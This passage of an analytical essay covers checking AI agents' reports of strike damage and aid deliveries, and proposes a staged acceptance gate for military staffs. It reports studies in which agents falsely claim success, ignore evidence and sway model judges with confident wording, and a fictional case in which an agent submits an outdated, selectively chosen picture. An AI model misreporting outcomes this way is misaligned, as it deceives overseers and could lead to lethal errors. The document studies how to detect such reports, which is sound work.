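Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the echoes in the two pictures, written as complex numbers, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over a small window of pixels. A value of 1 means no change, and 0 means nothing of the old pattern remains. For the 2020 Beirut port explosion, *Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation* (2025) treats a drop of more than 0.2 as a reliable sign of damage.

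Coherence also falls for harmless reasons, such as moving leaves or new construction, so analysts need a record of what is normal for each place. In *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War*, Scher and Van Den Hoek (2025) built this record from pre-war pictures and looked for sudden, lasting drops during the first year of the war. They compared their results with damage points from the United Nations' satellite center, UNOSAT (2025), whose analysts mark damage by eye on sharper pictures.

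According to the paper's abstract, the method detected 92.5 percent of the UN's damage points, but the results section gives that figure as overall agreement, which also counts places correctly classified as undamaged. The detection rate was 86.2 percent in areas suited to the method and 74.8 percent across all of Gaza. To estimate false alarms, the researchers ran the method on pictures from two years before the war, and it reported damage about 1 percent of the time.

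This radar method is good at mapping bombardment across a territory but poor at judging whether a bomb hit one aim point. The 1.2 percent false-alarm rate is for a city at peace. If it also held after a strike, a detection would be 0.862 / 0.012, or about 72, times as likely at a damaged place as at an undamaged one, which would raise the earlier example's starting estimate of 0.70 above 0.99. But staff need to know how often the signal changes when the bomb missed its target. Each pixel covers 40 meters, so a bomb that demolishes the house next door can change the same pixel. In such cases the false-alarm rate could be close to 100 percent, and a detection would add almost nothing.

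It is also hard to tie a detection to a particular strike. The satellites passed over Gaza about once a week, and Scher and Van Den Hoek found that a second look confirmed 64 percent of detections within 12 days and 80 percent within a month. *InSAR+* (Barthelme, Scher and colleagues, 2026) notes that the exact time of conflict damage is often unavailable. Still, the first map can come quickly. Van Den Hoek told Sharp (2026), in *Mapping Destruction*, that his laboratory's fastest Gaza update took four hours. The method was nearly unusable in Khartoum because the satellites had taken almost no pictures there before the war.

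The comparison also assumes that the UN points are accurate. Scher and Van Den Hoek cite a check after one earthquake, which found that the same kind of visual reading missed 26.8 percent of the damage, because a building's sides can fail while its roof looks intact. Van Den Hoek also told Sharp that seven assessments of damage in Lebanon gave "pretty wildly different results".

All these methods measure physical change. The UN's damage categories (destroyed, severely damaged and moderately damaged) don't show whether a building still functions. A power station can look intact after its control room has burned out, and a headquarters can keep operating in the basement of a ruined building. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) describes software that finds craters but cannot determine whether a field is safe or contains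 unexploded weapons. Even a more accurate building classifier would need another signal, such as intercepted transmissions, to judge function.

### Asking a model whether the agent succeeded

Staff could also have software read the agent's record and judge whether the task is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on two public sets of agent runs. The larger set, tau2-bench, contains 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. In each conversation, the agent changes records in a database while talking to a program that plays the customer. The benchmark then compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent claimed. By this test, 1,730 runs failed.

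Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A message that included a word such as "successfully" or a refund amount, with no admission of trouble, counted as false success. A message that included a phrase such as "I cannot", or that handed the customer to a human, counted as honest failure. Runs with both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A manual check of 200 runs agreed with the labels in 91.5 percent of cases, but it left out the ambiguous runs, which were a fifth of all failures and may include more false claims.

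| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

False successes made up 36 percent of all failures, ranging from 13 percent of GPT-5.2's failures to 79 percent of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it tended to use that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

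The second set comes from AppWorld, where coding agents do errands in simulated apps for payments, music or shopping. Some of these agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish, so there is no wording to interpret. All 1,879 runs that Advani used had failed, and in 75.8 percent the agent had written "success". This figure depends on Advani's selection, which left out two agent designs that always write "success" on completion and 3,120 runs that ended without any status.

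Advani then asked language models to judge whether the agents had completed their tasks, and scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. On the customer-service runs, no pairing of the five judges with the five sets of instructions scored above 0.65. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64 when it could not see the agent's closing message. Giving it the full specification of the task did not help (0.63).

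Confident wording explains much of this. Three of the judges rated runs with confident phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to complete than runs with admissions of failure, regardless of what had happened. Such judges penalize agents that honestly report failure.

On AppWorld the best judge scored only 0.54, and Advani concludes that judges there mistook long sequences of actions for completed work. But the judges were given 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and the task was incomplete in all 200 runs. A perfect judge, asked whether the task was completed, would have answered no every time and scored 0.5, so a score near 0.5 cannot show that the judges were bad. The customer-service test does not have this flaw, because it compared false successes with real ones. Its judges were models from 2024 and 2025, though, and newer ones may do better.

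A much simpler program did better on the same conversations. It counts words and word pairs and learns which combinations tend to accompany false success. On tasks it had not seen, it scored about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms. Among 1,000 completion claims of which 70 are false, it would flag 100, 50 of them correctly, and miss 20 false successes among the other 900.

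The program depends heavily on local vocabulary. When it trained on airline conversations and judged retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, a version of it recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. It is also easy to fool, because rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed its verdict, and the judges' verdicts, in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases. (Advani reports 0.95 for a similar program on AppWorld, but that program only separated failures that claimed success from failures that admitted it, which anyone could read from the status field.)

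The telecom figure is the most interesting for military purposes because the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. False success fell to 3 percent of failures, or 15 runs. This fits the idea that outside checking reduces false claims by agents, but it does not prove that checking was the cause. Only telecom had this arrangement, and its tasks also differed, involving device troubleshooting instead of refunds and bookings. The search phrases may suit refunds better than repaired phones, so some false claims in telecom may have gone unlabeled. Advani treats the finding as a hypothesis. A proper test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

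These percentages can't be used as rates for military tasks. They vary several-fold between models and domains, and although they count failures, they don't measure how often a strike or delivery fails. The simulated company's database is also a definitive record of what happened, and no airline customer tries to deceive the agent, whereas a commander has no such record of the enemy's radar and may face deception. The study does suggest what to measure in a military trial, and it gives reason not to rely on a model that reads only the report.

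### Agents that collect evidence and ignore it

A checking agent could request pictures and compare them with the report, but this helps only if the agent lets what it finds change its conclusion. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined whether agents do this in simulated and real laboratory work. In one task, the agent must identify the metals in an unknown solution. It can add chemicals, heat the sample or test it in a flame, but the sample is small, so it has to choose informative tests.

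The study ran three models through more than 25,000 attempts in eight kinds of work. For a smaller set of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, change of belief or commitment. This set contained 619 tasks, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* In 68 percent of them, the agent collected a result and carried on without using it. In 53 percent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It used several separate tests to examine one hypothesis in only 7 percent.

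The study also found that agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26 percent of runs. Science News presents this as the rate at which agents successfully used contradictory evidence, but the 26 percent is a share of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent. Ignoring evidence, which agents did in 68 percent of runs, does not always lead to a wrong answer. They did so most often, in 82 percent of runs, in routine procedures such as molecular simulation, where the best agents had nearly perfect scores. Agents did much worse when they had to infer something hidden, which is closer to judging whether a radar still works. One of the models under test labeled the runs, although people agreed with its labels on a sample of 25.

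*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) points to one reason. The experimenters reversed the data in biology problems so that the evidence supported a different answer. On ten problems about genes, agents followed the reversed data in 58 percent of runs, and in 93 percent when the experimenters replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. The agents could evidently read the data, but they often relied instead on what they already knew about the named genes.

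A strike order could have the same effect by leading an agent to expect wreckage. Withholding the order and the crew's report, as suggested earlier for human viewers, might make agents' assessments more accurate and would be worth testing. Science News describes an informal demonstration of the problem in which a man asked ChatGPT what would happen to a pen held at both ends if he let go of one. It predicted that the free end would drop. He then showed it live video in which the pen stayed level, and it answered that the pen had rotated as expected.

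Requiring software to keep more records does not seem to solve this. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) told agents, including one running GPT-5.6 Sol, to record each finding with its supporting evidence and to reread the records before answering. It concluded that such records cannot make up for evidence the agent overlooked. *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that agents often check whether their code ran and their files exist, but not whether their results fit the evidence. The equivalent for a strike report would be checking that every field is filled in, but not whether the evidence shows the reported effect.

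### What software may decide

The best argument for letting software decide routine matters is that often nobody would check them otherwise. If 340 reports arrive each day and staff can examine only 50, most are accepted unchecked. Human readers also get tired, and the earthquake check showed that they miss damage. Some effects can be confirmed without judgement. For example, an ordinary program can compare the protected-site list that a drone unit has loaded with the current one more reliably than a tired officer or a language model can. Letting software settle such matters could save time and leave people the difficult cases.

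The main argument against letting software accept reports is that when it wrongly accepts one, nobody looks again, so nobody discovers the error or corrects the software. One program may also make the same mistake at every similar target, and an enemy who works out how it judges reports can exploit that everywhere. Someone also has to decide which reports are routine, and can get that wrong. The strike on the shed in the opening example would have passed as routine because the order, the coordinates and the explosions all matched.

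Software should therefore have more freedom to keep a task open than to close it. It can flag doubtful reports, rank reports by how much they need human review, and request another picture without approval, since a needless request wastes only some sensor time. It can reasonably close a task when ordinary code reads the intended state directly and a mistake would be easy to undo. Neither condition holds when judging whether a strike destroyed a radar, so a person should decide that, using the software's estimate as one piece of evidence.

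Even software that only flags reports needs checking, because staff who trust it will stop reading the reports it passes. They should check a random sample of the unflagged reports against outside evidence. In the earlier example, 20 false successes remained among 900 unflagged claims, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two, and roughly one such sample in ten would contain none. One clean sample would therefore be weak evidence of how much the software misses, and staff would have to keep sampling for weeks to find out.

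## A gate for accepting strikes that an agent reports

An acceptance gate keeps a task open until someone other than the reporter has seen evidence that staff specified in advance. This gate is a proposal. No public document describes an armed force using one like it, but some of its parts come from rules that US staffs already follow when they assess strikes. US assessors label each damage judgement CONFIRMED (95 percent or more), PROBABLE (50 to 94 percent) or POSSIBLE (under 50 percent). The gate applies the same grades to reports from AI agents.

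### What policy already requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing, designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and displays that show operators the status of the weapon, though not what happened to the target. Its policy section has no rule on confirming what a strike achieved. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out an agent that only drafts strike orders and files reports. Agents of that kind are the likely ones for now, since there is no public sign that the department uses any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

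In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The deadline was September 3, and no updated version seems to be public. The memorandum comes closer to a gate than the directive does. It requires that AI systems be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and what results from it, and can correct it when necessary. This applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt, whether or not it is part of a weapon. But staff could meet the requirement while accepting every report unchecked, because it only requires that someone be able to monitor outcomes.

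Several proposals would extend the rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says it is unclear where AI agents fall under the directive, although AI already helps with steps before and after a weapon fires. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the software that connects those steps as a weapon system itself, which might bring such agents under the directive. A House version of the annual defense bill would require guidelines for AI that influences decisions about force. Its examples, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, range from operational planning to "engagement recommendation." They omit damage assessment, although advice to strike a target again is arguably a recommendation to engage. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill would have personnel consistently monitor any AI-enabled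 autonomous weapon in use, which again means monitoring the weapon.

The nearest existing parallel is in software development. Pentagon rules that took effect on September 8 treat AI-written code as unverified input and require a person to review and approve any AI change to functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models they used. A gate for strike reports would apply the same principle to an agent's statements about the world. Published rules are currently stricter for a programmer who uses AI to change a safety function than for an officer who receives an agent's report that a radar is destroyed.

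Even general monitoring is uncertain in practice. The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI encourage real-time monitoring, but they are a nonbinding memo. For a report published in October, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed ten officials working on AI weapons and tools. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

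A stricter, unpublished rule could exist. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not released it. Bloomberg reporters who saw the text say it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told them that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but it is unclear whether accepting a damage report counts as one. Little seems to have changed for human assessors, since the Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) still teaches the damage assessment method in the Joint Chiefs' existing instruction, CJCSI 3162. The syllabus lists a code for foreign military sales, so allied officers can apparently take the course. NATO adopted principles for responsible military AI in 2021, including reliability and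 traceability, but these are too general to determine when staff may accept a strike report. It is uncertain whether any ally has since written a stricter rule.

### How a task moves through the gate

Before the strike, staff record the intended effect, the approved aimpoint, the confidence level they need, a time limit and the sensors they expect to use. The agent can read this record but can't edit it. The task then moves through seven possible states.

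| State | Meaning | Evidence needed | Who may move the task there |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIMED | The agent has reported success | The report itself | The agent |
| ACTION CONFIRMED | The weapon left the aircraft or launcher | The weapon system's own release record | An ordinary program or the duty officer |
| HIT OBSERVED | The weapon struck the approved aimpoint | Video or pictures from after the release, compared with the approved aimpoint | An assessor outside the strike team |
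| EFFECT ASSESSED | The assessor has judged the damage and given a confidence level | Evidence from after the strike, if possible about whether the target still functions | The assessor |
| ACCEPTED | Others may plan on the effect | Confidence at or above the level set in advance | The commander or a named officer |
| REJECTED | The effect did not occur | Evidence of failure that meets its own confidence level | The commander or a named officer |
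| UNKNOWN | Time ran out before the evidence was good enough | None | A program, automatically |

A task can skip a state. If the radar in the opening example went silent for days but no camera had seen the bombs land, the assessor could move the task straight from ACTION CONFIRMED to EFFECT ASSESSED and note that the cause of the silence is uncertain. EFFECT ASSESSED does not mean the strike succeeded, because the assessor may have found no damage. UNKNOWN tasks reopen when new evidence arrives, and ACCEPTED tasks reopen if the radar starts transmitting again.

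### What the agent may contribute

The agent's report counts at most as weak evidence that the weapon hit its target. An agent usually has no sensor of its own, so when it reports that a missile hit, it is interpreting someone else's message or video. If that message came from the aircrew, the crew's report already counts, and the agent's report adds no evidence.

An agent's report of failure deserves more weight than its report of success, so the gate lets the agent's doubts keep a task open and prompt another look. But those doubts can't move the task to REJECTED, because that state may lead to a second strike.

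The agent is also not allowed to choose the evidence that closes its task. In the earlier example, one picture showing destruction would raise the estimate from 0.70 to 0.91. Suppose instead that the agent looks through five pictures with independent errors and submits the one that shows the most damage. If 20 percent of pictures of a surviving target look like destruction, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. For a destroyed target, that chance is almost 100 percent. A submitted picture showing destruction is then only about 1.5 times as likely if the target was destroyed as if it survived, and it raises the estimate to 0.78. The picture may be genuine, but the assessor can't see the four that the agent left out.

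Summaries have a similar problem, because they can leave out the doubtful parts of the evidence. The study of customer-service agents found that confident wording also makes language models more likely to judge a task complete, and it may sway human readers too. So the assessor should see the original video, release record or intercept before reading anything the agent has written about it.

These rules are less convenient, since agents are good at searching large archives. As a compromise, software could run a fixed search that staff wrote before the strike, such as one for every picture of the area taken in the two hours after impact, and show the assessor all the results. If there are too many, a program can pick a random sample.

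Separate roles matter for people too. The gate can use a drone crew's video of its own strike, but someone else should interpret it, because the crew's expectations can bias its judgement, as the strike cell's did in Kabul. Ideally, the officer who accepts the result should be someone who will suffer if it is false, such as the planner who must send transports past the radar. That officer has a reason to read the evidence carefully, but may also be in a hurry.

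A second agent is not automatically an independent check, because it may repeat the first agent's mistake if it runs on the same model or reads the same record. Giving it direct access to a different sensor would be more useful, although the telecom results suggested, but did not prove, that even a simple way to check the outcome may discourage false claims.

Other agents must not treat a claimed result as fact. Suppose an agent that plans flight routes reads "radar destroyed" on a shared map and sends the transports through. A third agent then cites the flight plan to report that the corridor is open. The original claim now appears in three places and seems well supported, though nobody has checked the radar. The command system should enforce the rule itself by presenting only accepted results as facts and labeling all others with their state. Telling agents to be careful would be a weak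 safeguard, because a summary can easily drop the word "claimed". Enforcing the rule will matter more if the Pentagon's planned Agent Network connects many agents to the same command systems.

### Thresholds, time limits and exceptions

The confidence needed for acceptance should rise with the harm a false report could do. Let *p* be the probability that the effect occurred, *L* the loss if staff accept a false report, and *W* the cost of keeping the task open for one more look. Accepting now has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so it makes sense when

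(1 − *p*)*L* < *W*, or *p* > 1 − *W*/*L*.

If accepting a false report would be 20 times as bad as taking another look, staff need 95 percent confidence in the report, which is where CONFIRMED begins. If it would be four times as bad, 75 percent is enough, and a PROBABLE judgement may be sufficient. For an air-defense radar that could shoot down a full transport aircraft, the ratio might be in the thousands, and no realistic assessment would reach the threshold. The planner should then route the aircraft as if the radar still worked.

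The formula assumes that another look would settle the matter. If the next picture is likely to show only smoke, waiting is less useful and the threshold falls. Nobody can put exact numbers on *L* and *W* during a war, but sorting targets into three or four classes beforehand would be practical. It would also make it harder to lower the standard after a strike, when everyone hopes it has worked.

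When time runs out, the task becomes UNKNOWN, never ACCEPTED. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area to break it off or get further input from its operator. If silence counted as success, a jammed data link or a busy satellite would improve the apparent results. If it counted as failure, it would encourage second strikes on targets that are already destroyed. A large campaign could leave hundreds of tasks marked UNKNOWN, but they would be just as uncertain under another label, and staff can use the list to decide where to send the next available drone.

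Commanders sometimes have to act without good evidence. US practice already allows an estimated damage assessment, which is based on weapon reliability and mission reports when no post-strike intelligence is available. The gate keeps this option through a signed exception, in which the commander records the estimate, the reason for relying on it, the decisions it covers and when it expires. The task stays UNKNOWN on everyone else's map so that other units can't mistake the estimate for a confirmed result. An agent may draft the form, but it may not supply the estimate or sign.

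Commanders who fear blame may refuse to sign and wait too long. That is a reason to treat exceptions as normal decisions and review only unusual patterns, such as a unit that uses an exception for every strike. The June memorandum already makes commanders responsible for the lawful use of AI at every level of command, so a signature would mostly make that responsibility visible.

### One strike from claim to acceptance

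In this fictional case, an enemy van parked beside a grain store is jamming satellite navigation along a supply road. A convoy leaves at 1130, and the commander wants the jammer off the air by 1100. Staff set the threshold at CONFIRMED and plan to use drone pictures and a signals receiver.

An agent drafts the strike order. It takes the coordinates from an old site file that lists the middle of the grain store, 140 meters from the van. A human officer sees the right target name and approves the order.

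| Time | What happens | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0842 | A drone crew fires a missile, which hits the grain store a minute later | Open |
| 0844 | The agent reports "jammer destroyed" | CLAIMED |
| 0846 | A second agent, planning the convoy's route, asks about the jammer. It receives "claimed, effect unconfirmed" and keeps the jammer in its plan | CLAIMED |
| 0847 | A program reads the drone's release record, which matches the order | ACTION CONFIRMED |
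| 0851 | The first agent uploads a satellite picture of a burned van. The program finds that the satellite took it at 0710 and refuses it | ACTION CONFIRMED |
| 0858 | The assessor compares the drone video with the approved aimpoint and sees that the missile hit 140 meters away | ACTION CONFIRMED |
| 0931 | The receiver, which has heard nothing since 0843, picks up jamming from the van | ACTION CONFIRMED |
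| 0936 | The assessor records that the jammer still works | EFFECT ASSESSED |
| 0938 | The operations officer signs the result | REJECTED |
| 0945 | The drone shows people fighting the fire at the grain store. The commander delays a second strike | REJECTED |
| 1022 | The people have left. With a new approval and the right coordinates, the crew fires again | New task |
| 1024 | The agent reports success | CLAIMED |
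| 1025 | The release record matches the new order | ACTION CONFIRMED |
| 1029 | The assessor sees on video that the missile hit the approved aimpoint | HIT OBSERVED |
| 1040 | A new drone picture shows a wrecked van, and the receiver hears nothing. The assessor judges the damage PROBABLE | EFFECT ASSESSED |
| 1100 | The time limit passes | UNKNOWN |
| 1108 | The commander signs an exception that lets the convoy leave on an estimate, carrying paper maps. It expires at 1400 | UNKNOWN |
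| 1325 | Drivers report that satellite navigation worked all along the road. The assessor raises the judgement to CONFIRMED, and the operations officer signs | ACCEPTED |

At 0847, the release record matched the order, but both were wrong because the crew had copied the agent's coordinates. The program could only check that the crew had fired at the ordered location. The assessor found the error by using the approved aimpoint, which the agent couldn't change. Comparing the agent's coordinates with the approved aimpoint before anyone fires would be even better, since a gate that checks reports after a strike can't undo damage to a grain store.

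The satellite picture was genuine, but it showed a van that had burned in an attack the week before. The agent uploaded it after the strike, so a program that checked the upload time would have accepted it. The gate has to check when the sensor took the picture and get the time zone right. If local time is three hours ahead of universal time, a program that reads 0710 local as 0710 universal will date the picture to 1010 local time, well after the first strike. The rule against evidence chosen by the agent would still have excluded the picture.

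The 48 minutes of silence were the most persuasive false evidence. The jammer's operators had probably switched it off when the missile landed nearby. If staff had accepted the silence at 0900, they would have wrongly concluded from a plausible report, a burned van and a quiet receiver that the strike had succeeded.

The second strike did work, but the gate could not confirm this by 1100. An hour or two of delay could cause harm elsewhere, and whether the commander was right to let the convoy go depends on how dangerous it was for the trucks to wait.

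### How the gate can fail

The most likely failure is that people approve whatever the agent reports. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flying task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to mention, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. An officer who sees "jammer destroyed" above a set of pictures is in a similar position to the people with the aid.

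Adding another reviewer may not help much. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) found that automation bias persisted in professional two-person crews, and that neither training about it nor on-screen prompts to verify the information had any effect. A gate that relies on two signatures and a box marked "I have checked the evidence" may do little to prevent it. In a related experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people made fewer such errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Staff could therefore go back to past approvals when better evidence arrives and tell each reviewer how often they were right.

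Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. This tendency leveled off among people who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, not trained assessors, but the result is a reason not to assume that a short course on AI will make reviewers more careful.

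A heavy workload makes reviewers more likely to approve claims out of habit. At the 340 strikes a day reported for the Iran campaign, one reviewer on duty around the clock would have about four minutes for each. The reviewer should at least record a judgement based on the evidence before seeing the agent's claim. Supervisors can also plant false claims and measure how many the reviewers catch, much as airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into baggage scans. They would have to keep the planted claims off the live map.

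Staff may also count one piece of evidence several times. A drone video can reach the gate as the video itself, an analyst's note about it and a map symbol based on the note. If staff treated these as three independent sources, the earlier method would give a probability of 99.5 percent. With the video alone, it gives 91 percent, which is below the threshold for CONFIRMED. The gate should group evidence by the original recording and count each group once, as the missile warning center does when it deletes the second copy of a report. If an analyst's note doesn't name its source, the note should not count toward the threshold until someone has traced the source.

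If commanders judge staff by the number of closed tasks, staff will find ways to close them. They can set low thresholds for difficult targets, split one strike into several easy tasks, or use exceptions to clear a backlog before a briefing, which can make the numbers misleading even if nobody lies. Briefings should show ACCEPTED, REJECTED and UNKNOWN tasks separately, along with the number of exceptions, and someone outside the unit should recheck a random sample. Even then, if a commander keeps complaining about the number of UNKNOWN tasks, that number will soon fall without any improvement in the evidence.

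A false finding of failure may be the most dangerous error, because it can lead to a needless second strike. It can happen if the assessor looks at the wrong building or a second jammer starts up nearby. Suppose, as before, that a source reports "survived" for 80 percent of surviving targets and 10 percent of destroyed ones. If the strike had a 0.70 chance of success, there is still a 23 percent chance after such a report that the target was destroyed. With a more accurate weapon that had a 0.90 chance, this rises to 53 percent, so a single report of failure is more likely to be wrong than right.

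By the time a second missile arrives, neighbors, firefighters and medics may have gathered at the site. The commander did not weigh the risk to them when approving the first strike, so that approval can't cover the second. The law of war also protects the wounded and the medical staff who treat them. Any further strike after a REJECTED result should therefore require a person's decision. It needs its own approval, independent evidence that the target still works, and live video of the site shortly before firing. The assessor should also say how the first strike failed, because that affects how close the rescuers are to the new aimpoint. They may be 140 meters away if the missile hit the wrong place, as in the jammer case, but they will be next to the target if the missile hit the right place and the target seems to have survived.

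## Confirming that a delivery arrived

Deliveries are in one respect easier to check than strikes, because an enemy has good reason to hide what a strike did, while people waiting for water or ammunition usually want to report that it hasn't come. But several people handle a delivery along the way, and each can truthfully report finishing their part while the goods sit at a border crossing or in someone else's truck.

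### Five claims in one word

"Delivered" can mean any of five things, and staff could ask for separate evidence of each from someone other than the sender.

| Claim | Independent evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatched | A carrier's scan as the load leaves | The scan reads the label, so an empty case passes |
| Released or unloaded | Overhead video of the drop zone, or the receiving depot's log | Video shows crates but not their contents |
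| Arrived at the right place | A location tag on the load | The tag may have come off or be on another load |
| Received by the intended people | A count by the recipients | Someone may have signed without opening anything |
| Usable on arrival | A later inspection | Goods can pass inspection and spoil the next day |

A location tag shows only where the tag is. If a crate bursts on landing, the tag may stay in the drop zone while the contents float down a river. A pallet tag also stops tracking the goods once workers repack them. At the Kerem Shalom crossing into Gaza, workers move aid from one set of trucks to another before it can go further. A UN spokesperson quoted in TRT World's *Around 100 aid trucks approved to enter Gaza* said that only five of the nine trucks cleared on one day had crossed, and that the UN did not have permission to collect those five until the next morning.

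Photographs of stacked crates are weak evidence of a delivery because one stack looks much like another. Checking when and where the picture was taken makes the evidence stronger. So does having the warehouse paint a number on the load on the morning of the delivery, because an older picture can't show that number.

People often sign for a delivery without checking it, so that the driver can leave. It is better to ask recipients how many cases they counted, without telling them how many to expect, because a tired clerk who sees "60" on the form is likely to write 60. The sender could also put a printed code inside each case, which recipients can report only if they have opened the case. Recipients may still misreport on purpose. A unit that fears a shortage may report too few cases, and a thief in the storeroom may report that everything arrived.

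A monitor who works for neither side of the handover can catch both, but usually has time to open only a few cases. Suppose 20 of 60 cases contain bricks. A monitor who opens five at random has a 12 percent chance of finding none of them, and opening ten cuts this to about 1 percent.

A delivery can arrive at the right place and still not reach the people who need it. On 25 May 2026, a Russian missile hit a World Food Programme warehouse in Ukraine that held enough food for 130,000 people, according to the *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026), the Lead Inspector General's quarterly review of Operation Atlantic Resolve, the US operation that supports Ukraine and European allies. In the same quarter, the US Army sent Ukraine surplus medical supplies that were close to their expiry date. Even an accurate count of that shipment would not show whether the supplies reached a hospital before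 they expired.

### Aid collected and aid that arrived in Gaza

The UN2720 Mechanism, named after a 2023 Security Council resolution, tracks aid that UN agencies and their partners send into Gaza. It records when trucks unload at a crossing, when other trucks collect the aid inside Gaza, and whether each load arrives or is intercepted on the way. The figures for May and September 2025 come from its monthly overviews (UN2720 Mechanism, 2025). The May figures cover only part of the month because aid resumed on the 19th.

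| Stage | May 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unloaded at a crossing | 12,300 t (625 trucks) | 29,200 t (1,618 trucks) |
| Collected inside Gaza | 6,200 t (330 trucks) | 24,800 t (2,262 trucks) |
| Arrived at the intended destination | 2,400 t (118 trucks) | 7,900 t (772 trucks) |
| Intercepted on the way | 3,800 t (212 trucks) | 16,900 t (1,491 trucks) |

In September, 32 percent of the collected weight arrived at its destination. But the overview uses "delivered" for the 29,200 tonnes that reached the crossings, so an agent that treated that figure as arrivals would overstate them nearly fourfold. Comparing truck counts would also hide the loss, because more trucks collected aid from the crossings than had unloaded it there. This is apparently because the trucks inside Gaza carried about 11 tonnes each, while those arriving at the crossings carried about 18.

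The overall figure of 32 percent also covers large differences between goods. Food made up 96 percent of the intercepted weight and 73 percent of what arrived, so only about a quarter of the collected food reached its destination, compared with nearly all the health supplies.

The UN defines "intercepted" aid as aid taken "either peacefully by hungry people or forcefully by armed actors", and the dashboard did not separate the two, according to The JC's *Nearly 90% of UN aid is intercepted before reaching intended recipients*. The Algemeiner's *Nearly 90 Percent of Gaza Aid 'Intercepted' Before Reaching Intended Recipients* (2025) described all of it as stolen. The figures show only that 4,111 of the 27,434 tonnes collected between 19 May and 1 August reached the planned destination. Some of the rest fed hungry civilians other than the intended recipients, but the data don't show how much.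 The distinction would matter less for ammunition, because any interception is a failure.

The evidence is weakest for the last step, delivery to families. None of the 325 missions that UN2720 monitors carried out was at a place where families collect food. Of those missions, 208 were at Kerem Shalom, 114 were at warehouses, and three involved loading or checks on restricted items. UNOPS (2025), the UN office that runs the mechanism, says it uses monitors on the ground and cross-checks with partners, subject to permission to enter. The arrival figures therefore probably rely heavily on the organizations that sent the aid. Those organizations would rather report success, so their figures are more believable when they show that most of the aid did not arrive. The totals are also slightly uncertain, because the September overview gives arrivals as 7,900 tonnes in one passage and over 8,200 in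 another.

Interceptions of supplies in Gaza fell within weeks of the ceasefire of 10 October 2025. A UN spokesperson quoted by CGTN (2025) said about 80 percent of collected supplies were intercepted from 19 May to 9 October, and 5 percent from 10 to 28 October. *Gaza Humanitarian Response* (2026), from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, counted 1,532 intercepted pallets out of 295,505 collected between the ceasefire and 11 February 2026, or about 0.5 percent. An agent that inferred arrival from collection would have been wrong about four times in five in the months before the ceasefire and about once in 200 times in the four months after it, and its reports could have been worded identically in both periods. Staff who use past delivery rates to decide how much checking a route needs have to update those rates whenever conditions change.

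### Weapons sent to Ukraine

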